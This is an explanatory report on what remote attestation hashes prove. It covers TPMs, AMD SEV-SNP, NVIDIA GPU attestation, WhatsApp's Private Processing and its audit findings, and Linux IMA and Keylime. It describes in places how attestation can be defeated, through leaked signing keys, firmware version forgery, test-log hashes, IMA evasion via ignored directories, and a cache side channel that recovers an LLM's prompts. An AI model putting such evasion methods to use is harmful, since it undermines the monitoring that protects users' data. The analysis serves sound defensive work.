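# What a matching software hash proves about a running system, and what it does not

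## How does a computer prove what software it started with?

In remote attestation, one computer sends another, over a network, evidence of the software it started with. The evidence is usually a set of cryptographic hashes, which serve as fingerprints of programs and files, and a signature made with a key held in the computer's hardware. Network operators use remote attestation to keep compromised machines off their networks. Owners of machine-learning models use it to release a decryption key only to a device in an acceptable state. It also gives people who send confidential data to someone else's data centre stronger assurance than the operator's promise. AI services have made this last use prominent, because large language models usually run on servers whose operators can ordinarily read whatever arrives there.

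A hash identifies software as it was when it was loaded. The service may then run for days, and how much anyone can infer from the hash about that period depends on what was hashed, what computed the hash and when.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for the field. The Internet Engineering Task Force issued it in January 2023. It distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about that machine. Attestation provides information about the machine's trustworthiness. The decision to trust it is made by the verifier, which checks the evidence against a policy, or by whoever relies on the verifier's result. Often the same program does the checking and relies on the result.

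### Hashes and the extend rule

A cryptographic hash function, written H, takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256 and 384 bits for SHA-384. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one bit of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output, or to find an input that produces an output chosen in advance. Two people with copies of a ten-gigabyte disk image can therefore check whether the copies match by comparing their SHA-256 hashes, which are 64 characters long in hexadecimal.

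A measurement is a hash of code or data, recorded so that the machine can report it later. A load-time measurement is one the machine takes when it starts up or loads the software, before that software runs.

Computers start in stages, with each stage loading the next, and there may be many of them. Storing every hash in protected hardware would need a protected store of unpredictable size. The usual answer is one register of fixed size with a peculiar restriction: until the machine restarts, software cannot write a value of its choosing into the register. It can only extend it, by the rule

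```
new value = H(old value || hash of the next component)
```

where the double bar means joining two strings end to end. Take a machine with three components, a firmware F, a bootloader B and an operating-system kernel K, and a register that starts at zero:

```
R0 = 000...0
R1 = H(R0 || H(F))
R2 = H(R1 || H(B))
R3 = H(R2 || H(K))
```

If an attacker replaces the bootloader with an altered one, B′, then H(B′) differs from H(B), and the second step gives a different value, R2′. The third step mixes R2′ with H(K), so the final value also differs from R3, even though the operating-system kernel is unchanged. Altered firmware changes all three values, while an altered kernel changes only R3. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the result.

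Once it runs, the altered bootloader might try to repair the record. It would have to find a string x for which H(R2′ || x) equals R3, but the hash function makes it infeasible to find an input that produces an output fixed in advance. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of a practical guide, that because extending is a one-way hash, nobody can remove a measurement once it is in.

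This works only if each component measures the next one before handing over control. If the altered bootloader could run first and then submit its own measurement, it would submit the hash of the original. The verifier also can't tell from the final value which component changed, so machines that use such registers also keep an ordinary, unprotected list of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the chain from this list, and if someone has altered the list, the result won't match the value in the register.

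### Three things that get measured

The oldest common arrangement uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most personal computers, which contains registers of the kind just described. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating-system kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. The TPM only records the measurements that other components send it, so its record is only as reliable as the component that took the first measurement. Nothing earlier in the chain can measure that component, so a verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it is trustworthy.

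A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software. Many VMs can share one physical machine, managed by a program called the hypervisor. In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a VM's memory. A confidential VM is a whole VM running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chip maker AMD's version; Intel's equivalent is TDX. AMD designed its version on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and hardware checks detect attempts to tamper with that memory.

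The hypervisor, however, has to load the initial software into the virtual machine's memory. The AMD Secure Processor therefore computes a launch digest, which is a hash of the confidential VM's initial memory. The Secure Processor is a small, separate processor on the same chip, with its own firmware, and the hypervisor cannot read its internal state.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out the steps, starting with a digest of zero. The hypervisor gives the firmware the initial memory in pages, and for every four kilobytes the firmware replaces the digest with the SHA-384 hash of a record. For an ordinary page, the record contains the current digest, the hash of the page's contents, the page's type and access permissions, and the address at which the page will appear inside the virtual machine. This is the extend rule with a few more fields. The record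 includes the address because the same pages arranged differently could form a different program. When the hypervisor ends the launch, the firmware fixes the digest and accepts no more pages by this route. The virtual machine cannot execute its first instruction until then.

A TPM register accumulates hashes that successive pieces of software submit during startup, and software can keep extending it afterwards. A launch digest instead describes one memory image, and a processor outside that image computes it before any of the image runs. The service's designer decides how much software the image holds. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running packaged applications in confidential VMs, the launch measurement covers software from the firmware up to the ordinary programs that run on the operating-system kernel. Other designs keep the image small and leave more software to later steps.

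Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own security mechanism because data must be unencrypted in a GPU's memory for the GPU to compute on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the mechanism NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation of chips. It works only with a confidential VM, extending the VM's protection to the GPU and encrypting the traffic between them. The measurements mainly cover NVIDIA's own firmware, along with the GPU's configuration, and not the customer's program.

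The GPU also checks NVIDIA's signature on firmware before starting it, which neither a TPM nor a launch digest does by itself. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but a vendor's old and faulty versions have valid signatures too, so a verifier may also want a measurement, which records the version present. The GPU signs its own report with a key that traces back to one burned into the chip at manufacture. Much of the mechanism is undocumented, so Gu and colleagues pieced it together from patents, a conference talk and intercepted traffic. Their sources conflict on which of the GPU's internal processors produces the report.

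### From a hash to a signed report

A digest inside a processor is of no use to somebody on the other side of the network. An attestation report carries it there: a statement of measurements and platform state, signed with a key that the hardware holds. On AMD's system the software in the virtual machine can ask the secure processor for a report at any time, and as often as it likes. These are the fields in AMD's format that matter most here:

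| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | 384 bits | The launch digest |
| REPORT_DATA | 512 bits | Anything the virtual machine supplies when it asks for the report |
| POLICY | 64 bits | Rules fixed at launch, for example whether the hypervisor may use debugging functions |
| REPORTED_TCB | 64 bits | The firmware versions from which the processor derived the signing key |
| CHIP_ID | 512 bits | An identifier for the individual chip, unless the operator has masked it |
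| SIGNATURE | 512 bytes | A signature over all the other fields |

The processor derives the signing key from its firmware versions and a secret fused into the chip at the factory, so the key is specific to that chip and those versions. AMD issues a certificate for the corresponding public key, signed with an intermediate key that AMD's root key has signed. A verifier that holds the public root key can therefore establish that a genuine AMD processor signed the report and that nobody has altered it since.

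At this point the verifier has a 384-bit number. To interpret it, the verifier needs a reference value, which is the hash it expects to see. A software publisher can compute one from a release and post it on a public list or log, and anyone who has the same files and knows the launch settings can compute it too. Asad and colleagues point out that the report doesn't indicate which measurements belong to trustworthy software, so the verifier has to know that from another source. Birkholz and colleagues add that the comparison can use tests other than equality. For a version number, it usually makes sense to check that it meets a stated minimum.

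Anyone can copy a report, so a valid one does not prove that users are connected to the machine that produced it. An operator could start a confidential VM with the expected software, collect a genuine report from it, and present that report to users from an ordinary server that records everything they send. The signature would still be valid and the hash would still match.

The 512-bit REPORT_DATA field closes this gap. The software in the confidential VM generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in its encrypted memory, and puts a hash of the public key into the field. The user's device then sets up its encrypted connection with that public key. Only a machine that holds the private key can complete the connection, so a server with just a copied report cannot. AMD's specification mentions this use, but the secure processor does not interpret the field. Its signature shows that the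 contents came from a virtual machine with the stated launch digest. The verifier relies on the measured software to put the hash of a key in the field and to keep the private key inside the VM.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices in a conversation hold the keys. A language model that summarises unread messages or suggests a reply needs the readable text, and models of useful size do not fit on a phone. In April 2025 Meta, WhatsApp's owner, announced a system called Private Processing, which is meant to let users send messages to a model on Meta's servers without making them available to Meta, WhatsApp or anybody else. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version October 20, 2026) describes the design in enough detail to follow a request through it.

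The models run in confidential VMs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, connected to NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The app first obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that a request comes from a real WhatsApp client but not which user sent it. It then contacts Meta through a relay, run by another company, Fastly, that removes the phone's internet address. Meta's systems choose a confidential VM without receiving the user's identity, so an attacker who had compromised a single machine could not steer a particular person to it. The chosen VM runs an orchestrator program, which sends work to other confidential VMs that run the models, then assembles the answer. These VMs must attest to one another before they exchange user data. According to Meta, none of them keeps messages after the session.

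The phone acts as the verifier for the connection itself. It sends a random number in its opening message. A program in the confidential VM, the attestation agent, generates a new key pair and creates a bundle containing the random number, AMD's certificates and proofs about the software. The agent then requests an attestation report with digests of the public key and the bundle in the REPORT_DATA field, and returns everything in a certificate. The phone checks the signatures up to AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and checks that the firmware meets the minimum versions and the processor settings are permitted. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent and that the key in the certificate matches its digest in the report. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.

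The reference values come from a log that the internet company Cloudflare keeps. Before Meta deploys a new version of a component, it submits the component's hash to the log, and Cloudflare returns a signature confirming the entry. The bundle includes this signature. The app doesn't need a list of approved hashes because it holds the key for checking Cloudflare's signatures. It accepts a hash that has a valid signature in the right category and has not expired or been revoked. This lets Meta replace the virtual machine's base image every week, as it says it does, without releasing a new version of the app each time.

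What those hashes cover depends on how the machine starts. Meta describes a chain of five steps, in which each layer, once verified, verifies the next:

1. The AMD Secure Processor computes the launch digest. It covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small temporary file system for the early part of start-up) and the command line, a string of settings that the operating-system kernel receives when it starts.
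2. The initial RAM disk has to match the hash that went into the launch digest.
3. Code in the initial RAM disk hashes the root filesystem, which holds the rest of the operating system, and compares the result with a SHA-256 value stored in the RAM disk. The root filesystem contains the attestation agent and a package loader, which brings in further files.
4. On machines with a GPU, the confidential VM obtains the GPU's report and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If they do not match, the virtual machine shuts down.
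5. The attestation agent checks the hashes and log signatures of the application container, an isolated package that holds the service's own program and the files it needs, and includes them in every attestation it gives.

AMD's hardware hashes only the items in the first step, so the user gets less direct evidence about everything after that. The evidence for the root filesystem is still fairly strong, because its expected hash is stored in the initial RAM disk. An altered root filesystem will fail the comparison with that hash unless the RAM disk is altered too, which changes the launch digest. The launch digest therefore identifies both the RAM disk and the root filesystem.

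The launch digest does not include the container's hash. The attestation agent reports that hash in the bundle, and AMD's signature on the bundle's digest shows only that a virtual machine with this launch digest supplied it. The hash is reliable evidence of which container is running only if the agent and the loader work correctly. The white paper says Meta split the container from the base image so that it could build, test and publish them separately.

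The confidential VM, not the phone, verifies the GPU. The checks that Meta lists for the phone cover the AMD report and the log signatures, so the phone relies on the measured start-up code to have checked the GPU and to have shut the machine down if the comparison failed. *C8s* instead puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for a verifier to check along with the measurement from the CPU.

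Private Processing is a better example than most because an outside security firm, Trail of Bits, has also audited it. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, dated August 2025, covers twelve weeks of effort and lists 28 findings: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. According to the firm's April 2026 account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Meta resolved 16 of the findings fully before launch and 4 partly. It left 8 open, all of low or informational severity, and gave the auditors a reason for each. The October 2026 white paper describes the system after those repairs. This report later uses individual findings as evidence of where a matching hash fell short.

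## What does a matching hash prove, and on what assumptions?

Suppose a phone has checked an attestation report from a server. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to AMD's root key, and the launch digest matches an approved hash. Strictly speaking, the phone has learned only that somebody signed a statement with a private key that AMD had certified. According to the statement, a certain region of memory had a certain hash when a virtual machine was about to start.

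The phone's owner wants to know something else, namely that software they approve of is handling their data properly. Getting from the signed statement to that conclusion takes eight premises:

1. Only genuine hardware holds the signing key. If somebody has copied the key out of a chip, an ordinary computer can sign the same statement.
2. The firmware reports truthfully and has the current security patches. The firmware fills in the attestation report, so an attacker who controls it can make it sign a false hash.
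3. The hash function resists collisions, meaning that nobody can construct two different memory images with the same hash.
4. The attestation report belongs to this connection and is fresh, not a copy of an earlier one.
5. The measurement is complete. It covers everything that determines how the system behaves, including its configuration.
6. Nothing that matters has changed since the measurement.
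7. The reference value stands for software that somebody has examined.
8. That software does what the user wants, which even a careful examination may fail to establish.

If one of these premises is false, the signature can still be valid and the hash can still match. The phone can check some of the premises itself, for example by requiring a fresh random number or a minimum patch level. It cannot detect whether someone has copied a key out of a chip, or whether the software's reviewers missed a flaw.

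Collision resistance is the safest assumption on the list. The fastest known method of finding two inputs with the same SHA-384 hash takes about 2^192 computations. An outsider who wanted to replace an approved image would have a harder task, because the replacement would have to match an existing hash. A software publisher could use any matching pair, because it could prepare both images itself, then show one to reviewers and run the other. The publisher of an AI service is often also its operator, so users need protection against this attack too.

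The assumptions about keys and firmware require more trust. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design assumes that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys secure and distributes authentic certificates, and that the secure processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws. The design also assumes that whoever houses the running machine will not physically attack the chip. In a cloud, that company usually runs the hypervisor too, and in that role the design treats it as hostile. Meta has both roles in Private Processing.

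### Signing keys that leaked

In the full Trail of Bits audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) counted Meta insiders with physical access among the possible attackers. They wrote that the system could withstand these attackers only if nobody could extract secrets from "any AMD SEV-SNP CPU to which clients may connect". When the audit began, that meant any such processor in the world, because the WhatsApp app did not check which chip had signed an attestation report.

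Some of those secrets were already public. Researchers had extracted keys from AMD processors in 2021 by disturbing the chips' power supply, and signing keys from compromised processors were available online. AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for the affected chips. The auditors recorded this as a high-severity finding, TOB-WAPI-10. In their scenario, engineers at Meta place a machine between the phones and the real service, sign attestation reports with one of the published keys, and read the messages that arrive, all without needing a confidential VM.

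The auditors recommended that Meta issue its own certificates to authorised servers, or that the app carry a list of permitted chips. Either way, the app would have to read the chip's identifier from AMD's certificate rather than from the CHIP_ID field in the attestation report, because anyone with a stolen key can write anything in that field.

Meta partly fixed the problem. It now records a server's hardware identifiers when the server first joins the system, to detect unexpected changes, and publishes a digest of each chip's certificate in a Cloudflare log. Meta considers this sufficient protection for now and plans a cryptographic proof of each server's identity, which it says will resolve the issue fully. Hess and colleagues replied that the enrolment process does not fully establish where the processors came from or whether anybody has tampered with them, and that outsiders cannot check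 this from the log. The log should help with keys publicly known to be compromised, because researchers can look for them among the entries, but a key secretly taken from one of Meta's own servers would look like any other entry.

AMD also offers cloud companies another signing key, which it provides to their enrolled machines and which does not identify the individual chip. Asad and colleagues consider the two kinds of key equivalent for a verifier, apart from this difference. The auditors advised Meta against using the alternative key because an insider could extract it from a single compromised processor that never appeared in any log. The two assessments differ because they consider different threats. A verifier loses little by not knowing a chip's identity if all chips are sound, but it also loses the main means of excluding a compromised one.

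### Firmware that misstates its own version

Firmware flaws are common enough that AMD designed its signing keys to survive them, by making each key depend on the firmware's version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the derivation. Simplified to one layer of firmware, with version numbers from 0 to 255, it is a chain of hashes that starts from the chip's fused secret, the root secret:

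```
s(255) = root secret
s(254) = H(s(255))
s(253) = H(s(254))
...
```

Firmware with version v receives a value derived from s(v). Hashing produces the values for older versions, but getting the value for a newer version would require reversing H. An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore sign as version 3 or below, but not as version 10. AMD issues a separate certificate for each version's key and writes the version in the certificate. Only code in the chip's read-only memory should handle the root secret.

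This protection works only if the verifier checks the version number in the certificate. The WhatsApp app instead checked the one in the attestation report, which the firmware writes. The auditors recorded this as finding TOB-WAPI-8. Compromised old firmware could have put the newest version number in the report and signed it with its old key. The certificate for that key would still have shown the older version, but the app did not compare the two.

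Meta fully resolved this finding. Every attested connection now compares the processor microcode and secure processor firmware versions in AMD's certificate with those in the attestation report. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, the phone also sends with each request the minimum versions it accepts. For each version, the service takes the higher of the phone's minimum and its own, and applies it to the other confidential VMs that will handle the data. A phone with an up-to-date app can therefore raise the minimum versions required of machines it never contacts directly.

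The repaired check assumes that the root secret is safe. Shen and Qin extracted that secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the host computer and its firmware storage, which is the kind of attacker SEV-SNP is meant to resist. Anyone with the root secret can compute the key for every version, including the newest, and AMD's certificate for the newest key is genuine. Comparing the version in the certificate with the version in the attestation report then cannot expose a forged report, because both versions are current and consistent with the signature.

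AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on an earlier flaw that it had disclosed. That flaw lets an attacker run custom firmware on the secure processor, and AMD cannot fix it in chips it has sold because it is in read-only code. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's 2021 remedy for SEV-SNP users was to rely on the versioned keys to expose outdated firmware. The new attack removes that remedy, so the earlier disclosure is a weak reason for taking no action. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. A year earlier, the WhatsApp auditors had advised Meta to accept only chips from the next generation, Genoa, or later, because of cheap physical attacks on the older ones.

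### The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also obtained or misused signing keys in other ways. TEE.fail is a physical attack that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Shen and Qin report that it can extract the key that underlies attestation from Intel's TDX. Kaiser (2026), an engineer at NVIDIA, says in the conference talk *If it's shared, it's vulnerable* that the parts for the attack cost about $1,000.

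Other attacks need no physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde redirected traffic on the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor, and so interfered with the secure processor while it was setting up the system. They could then read and change a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. Kaiser lists another software attack, BreakFAST, that forges reports through the same internal network. An attacker who can make a genuine secure processor issue a false report doesn't have to steal its key.

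AMD has released updates with higher version numbers to address flaws in firmware and microcode. A verifier can then raise the minimum version it accepts and refuse machines without the update, provided that the root secret has not leaked. The newest report format also lists active mitigations, so a verifier can distinguish a machine that has applied one from a machine that only runs newer firmware.

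Physical attacks remain outside AMD's threat model, although the company has begun to address some. After researchers showed that a falsified memory module could expose protected data, AMD added a memory check at startup, and the attestation report now records whether the check was completed. A later attack, Battering RAM, evades such checks with a cheap device that starts interfering only after startup.

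Asad and colleagues argue that the physical attacks confirm AMD's decision to exclude them from the threat model. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's owner to guard the machines and worries only about its software and administrators, but less reassuring to WhatsApp users, whom Private Processing is supposed to protect from the owner. For them, the auditors recommended measures outside the processor: locked enclosures, numbered tamper-evident seals, and third-party inspections. Users would then rely partly on the inspectors for evidence that a key is still inside its chip.

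### Approved by which list?

Even if the report is truthful, the verifier still has to look up the hash. Cloudflare kept several logs of hashes for Meta, each identified by a label called a namespace. Besides the main log, there were test logs, which nobody monitored and which had few controls on who could add entries. The WhatsApp app checked Cloudflare's signature but not the namespace, so it accepted a hash from any of the logs. This finding, TOB-WAPI-20, was also of high severity.

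An engineer at Meta could have exploited it with genuine hardware. In the auditors' scenario, the engineer writes a version of the service that copies out users' requests, enters its hash in a test log, and sends users to that version. AMD's processor measures the malicious image correctly, and Cloudflare's signature is valid. The hash matches an entry in the test log, which no reviewer has any reason to check.

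The same omission allowed one legitimate service to be mistaken for another. A request meant for the component that screens a model's output could have gone to the one that writes summaries, because both had valid entries.

Meta resolved the finding by giving the app a fixed set of trusted namespaces, so that it rejects entries from test logs. When the auditors reviewed this fix, the app still did not require entries to be in the namespace of the service it was connecting to. The October 2026 white paper describes a stricter rule for the virtual machine's own measurement, under which phones accept only entries in the namespace of the service they connect to. Other components have their own policies.

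The log also depends on trust in Cloudflare, which keeps it. Some transparency logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, which lets outsiders check that the keeper has not altered or removed anything. Meta says Cloudflare's log has no such structure. The auditors listed this dependence on one honest keeper as an informational finding, TOB-WAPI-27, which remained unresolved. Meta answered that an attack would require two companies to work together, and that later versions will let others verify the entries cryptographically. For now, finding the right hash in the right namespace shows that Meta submitted it and Cloudflare signed it, but not that anyone examined the software.

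### How strongly people word the claim

Descriptions of attestation differ in how many of the eight premises they assume, sometimes within a single document. Asad and colleagues begin by writing that a virtual machine can prove to a remote verifier "exactly what code it is running". This claim about the present assumes that the measurement was complete and that nothing has changed since. They are more careful in their discussion of threats, where they write that attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct, and that a measurement is "identity, not behavior".

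Meta's white paper makes larger claims. It describes attestation as the hardware's signed guarantee that measured software "is running over a certain input". That covers the input as well as the program, but the launch digest covers only the initial memory. Elsewhere Meta writes that attestation provides "assurances on what is done with that data". A hash cannot give such assurances unless someone has examined the software and correctly judged what it does. The white paper describes other measures for this purpose, including the public log and the release of software to researchers, but in that sentence Meta credits attestation with the assurances.

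In its white paper, Meta writes that defeating the attestation method would require collusion with its hardware vendors and is therefore out of scope. But researchers extracted the published AMD keys without AMD's help, which contradicts this claim. The white paper's later list of threats is a better guide to the risk. It includes physical attacks and previously compromised machines, with data-centre security as one of the defences.

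*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways in which regulators or companies could govern AI models while the models are in use, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. This rating covers whether the technology is available, not whether it resists attack. The finding holds only if the deployer, the company that runs the model, cooperates and users have low to medium capability. Ansari notes that a hostile deployer might subvert attestation or lie about which model is running. The paper rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself.

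Ansari's condition removes much of the difficulty, because a cooperative company doesn't use leaked keys, hide configuration from the measurement or enter malicious software in a test log. It also makes the claim much less useful to somebody who doubts the deployer. The following table compares the wordings and refers to the premises by their numbers in the list.

| Source | What the wording offers | Premises it takes for granted |
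|---|---|---|
| Asad and colleagues, on threats | Proof of what code the machine loaded | 1 to 3 |
| Asad and colleagues, in their abstract | Proof of exactly what code the machine is running | 1 to 6 |
| Meta, defining attestation | A guarantee that measured software is running over a certain input | 1 to 6 |
| Meta, introducing its security technologies | Assurances about what happens to the data | 1 to 8 |
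| Ansari, on all twenty mechanisms | Readiness against a cooperative deployer | As an open condition, that the deployer does nothing to falsify 1, 2 or 4 to 8 |

Kaiser makes a different objection, that attestation is necessary but may be insufficient even when it works. The talk's main example is TDXRay, a 2026 attack on a language model in a confidential virtual machine that used Intel's TDX. The attacker ran another virtual machine on the same processor and observed which parts of the shared cache (a small, fast memory) the model's software used as it split the prompt into tokens. This was enough to reconstruct the prompt word for word, even though the encryption was intact and the attestation was valid.

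The attack worked without a stolen key, a false report or altered software. It shows that "handling my data properly" also depends on how well the hardware separates the programs that share it, which no hash of the software can establish. Kaiser's remedy is to give each customer a whole physical machine. This removes other customers who might watch the cache, but the company still has physical access to the machine.

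## What does the hash say about code loaded later?

The launch digest covers only what was in memory before the virtual machine ran its first instruction. A virtual machine loads much of its code after that, even when it has a whole physical machine to itself. An AI server, for example, typically runs an operating system, a Python interpreter, many libraries, the service's own program and a model, and the digest covers only the parts that were in memory at launch. If two virtual machines start from the same image and one later fetches a malicious plug-in, their launch digests are still identical, and either can obtain a genuine attestation report.

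Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023) point out in *SinClave* that ordinary server software is designed to load code late. The web servers Apache and NGINX load optional features as modules, and a language interpreter runs programs that it loads after it starts. (Environment variables can also make a program load a library, but the next section covers them as part of configuration.) A developer could build every library into the program beforehand, so that the measurement covers them all. According to Gregor and colleagues, this makes programs larger and slower to start, and it takes a lot of engineering work for libraries as complex as TensorFlow.

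The launch digest can indirectly cover a file loaded later if the measured image contains the file's expected hash and code that refuses any other file. Private Processing's root filesystem is covered this way. If the image contains only a file name or a web address, the digest does not determine the file's contents. A verifier's conclusions about later code therefore depend on how the measured software handles new files. It can record each file and run it, refuse files that are not on a list, or accept no new code.

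### Recording every file

Linux has a recording system, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which researchers at IBM introduced. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, started from a difficulty with the TPM registers that record a computer's start-up. Start-up follows a fixed order, so the register ends at a predictable value. Once the operating system is running, programs load in an order that depends on what people do with the machine, and nobody can predict the final value. IMA therefore keeps a list of individual hashes in the operating-system kernel's memory and uses a TPM register to protect the list. It works as follows:

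1. A program asks the operating-system kernel to load a file as executable code.
2. The operating-system kernel hashes the whole file before any of it can run.
3. If the hash is new, the operating-system kernel adds it to the list and extends the register with it.
4. The code runs.

A malicious program can alter the list once it is running, but by then its own hash is in the register.

To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The machine returns the list and a statement, signed by the TPM, that contains the register's value and the random number. The verifier repeats each extend step in the list, as it would for a start-up record, and compares the result with the register's value. If the two match, it looks up each entry among the hashes of known software. An unknown entry may be a new version, an unfamiliar program or a tampered file.

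Sailer and colleagues tried this on a machine they attacked with lrk5, a rootkit (a set of programs that hides an intruder's presence). On the healthy machine, entry 110 was the system's logging program, syslogd. After the attack, a second syslogd with a different hash appeared as entry 525, because the rootkit had replaced the original. The lists stayed short because IMA records identical contents only once. A typical web server accumulated about 250 entries, and the workstation one of the researchers used to write the paper had fewer than 500.

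IMA does not block the software it records, so it can only show what a machine has already loaded. Sailer and colleagues describe how a machine could still hide malicious software. It could pass a check, run the software while processing a customer's transaction, restart into a clean state and pass a second check. To detect this, they propose adding to the list the value of a TPM counter that increases at every restart. If the later list begins with the whole earlier list, the machine has not restarted between the checks, and the later list includes anything it loaded during the transaction.

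Somebody could also change a file after IMA hashes it and before a program reads it (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap). Linux blocks changes to a file while a program is using it as executable code, but it doesn't protect scripts and configuration files this way. If someone tries to write to one of these files while the program that triggered its measurement still has it open, IMA extends the register with a random number and discards the number. No list will match the register after that, so the machine fails every check until it restarts.

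### What the list leaves out

Scripts are the largest omission. The operating-system kernel can identify a compiled program because the request to load it marks it as executable code. An interpreter opens a script like any other file, so the kernel cannot distinguish it from data. Sailer and colleagues modified one interpreter, the command shell bash, to have its scripts measured before running them, which added 60 to 70 entries on a desktop machine. They expected to need more help from application programmers to cover languages such as Perl and Java.

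The difficulty remained two decades later. In February 2025 Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described it to the developers of Linux's integrity software after experiments with IMA. IMA measures a script if a user runs it directly, but measures only the interpreter if the user starts the interpreter and passes it the same script as an argument. An administrator could have IMA measure every file that any program reads, but Wang expected the workload to be unmanageable and the performance unbearable. He thought interpreters would have to report which of their inputs were code.

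IMA measures files, so it also misses code that a running program creates in its own memory. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a measured program can inject instructions without loading a file. Legitimate services also create code in memory when they use just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which translates a program into machine code while the service is running. AI services use it to generate code for GPUs. Sailer and colleagues accepted this limit by assuming that a program's hash is enough to describe its behaviour, including any ability to change itself.

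Administrators add exclusions of their own, because some files change too often to have reference values. Keylime is an open-source system that collects IMA lists from many servers and checks them repeatedly. The sample IMA policy in its *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* guide turns off measurement for several special file systems that the operating-system kernel uses to present information about itself. Keylime's own policy can also ignore chosen directories, and Wang found that an attacker can exploit this because IMA normally records a file only once. The attacker runs a program from an ignored directory, so IMA adds its hash to the list but Keylime disregards the entry. The attacker then moves the program to a directory that Keylime checks. If the move stays within one file system, IMA treats the program as the same file and adds no new entry, so the program can keep running unnoticed until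 the machine restarts.

For the same reason, the list doesn't show a return to old software. Suppose a server runs a vulnerable version of a program in January and its administrator installs a fixed version in February. If an attacker starts the January version again in March, the list doesn't change, because the old hash is already there.

### Keylime in practice

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which the researchers ran a script that was not on the server's list of permitted files. Keylime could detect such a violation in under one second, and it took about three seconds in all to revoke the server's key and cut its connections to the other machines. Wang's later experiments suggest that the result might have been different if the researchers had passed the script to an interpreter as an argument.

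Three seconds may be fast enough to stop an intruder from spreading through a company's data centre, but it is too slow to protect a private message sent to an AI service, because malicious code can copy the message in much less time and nobody can take the copy back.

False alarms are the other practical problem. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) summarise a case study of Keylime in which Ruffin and colleagues showed experimentally that unexpected operating-system updates make healthy machines fail attestation. They also identified five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. Dynamically generated policies mitigate both problems, according to Sasaki and colleagues, but the checking still depends on continuous online monitoring.

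Every new version of a program has a new hash. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier therefore cannot tell from an unfamiliar hash whether a vendor has repaired the program or an intruder has replaced it. As a remedy, it describes adding digital signatures to the list, so that the software's publisher vouches for each new hash. Linux distributions have begun to supply such signatures. According to *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI*, an optional plug-in in Fedora 42 adds Fedora's signature to every file that the package manager installs. A verifier can then recognise authentic Fedora files with a single public key instead of a list of known hashes.

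Relying on signatures removes many false alarms but supports a weaker conclusion. As with NVIDIA's signed firmware, outdated versions still have valid signatures, and so does an interpreter or debugging tool that should not be on a server handling private messages. A verifier that checks only signatures learns who published each file, but must find out separately whether the file should be there.

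Sasaki and colleagues use IMA to address a different gap in attestation. Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, isolates part of one program in an area of memory called an enclave, and attestation covers only the enclave. A malicious program can therefore call a genuine enclave, feed it false inputs and misuse its answers without changing the enclave's measurement. In their design, a monitoring program hashes each application that calls the enclave, every time it calls, and the evidence includes this hash. The design assumes that nobody can modify the operating-system kernel after start-up. SGX was designed to protect enclaves even from a hostile operating system, so the additional evidence requires trust in a kernel that SGX users otherwise don't have to trust.

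### Registers for confidential VMs

Intel's TDX gives each confidential VM four runtime measurement registers in addition to its equivalent of the launch digest. Each holds 384 bits and starts at zero. Software inside the VM extends them by the usual rule, using SHA-384, and their values appear in every attestation report. Start-up software commonly uses three, which leaves one for applications. A verifier checks each register by replaying a list, as it would for IMA.

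Gregor and colleagues write that neither AMD's nor Intel's confidential VMs take measurements during computation. This is true of the hardware, which never checks for new code by itself. If software in a TDX virtual machine loads a plug-in without first extending a register, the report will not show that the plug-in was loaded.

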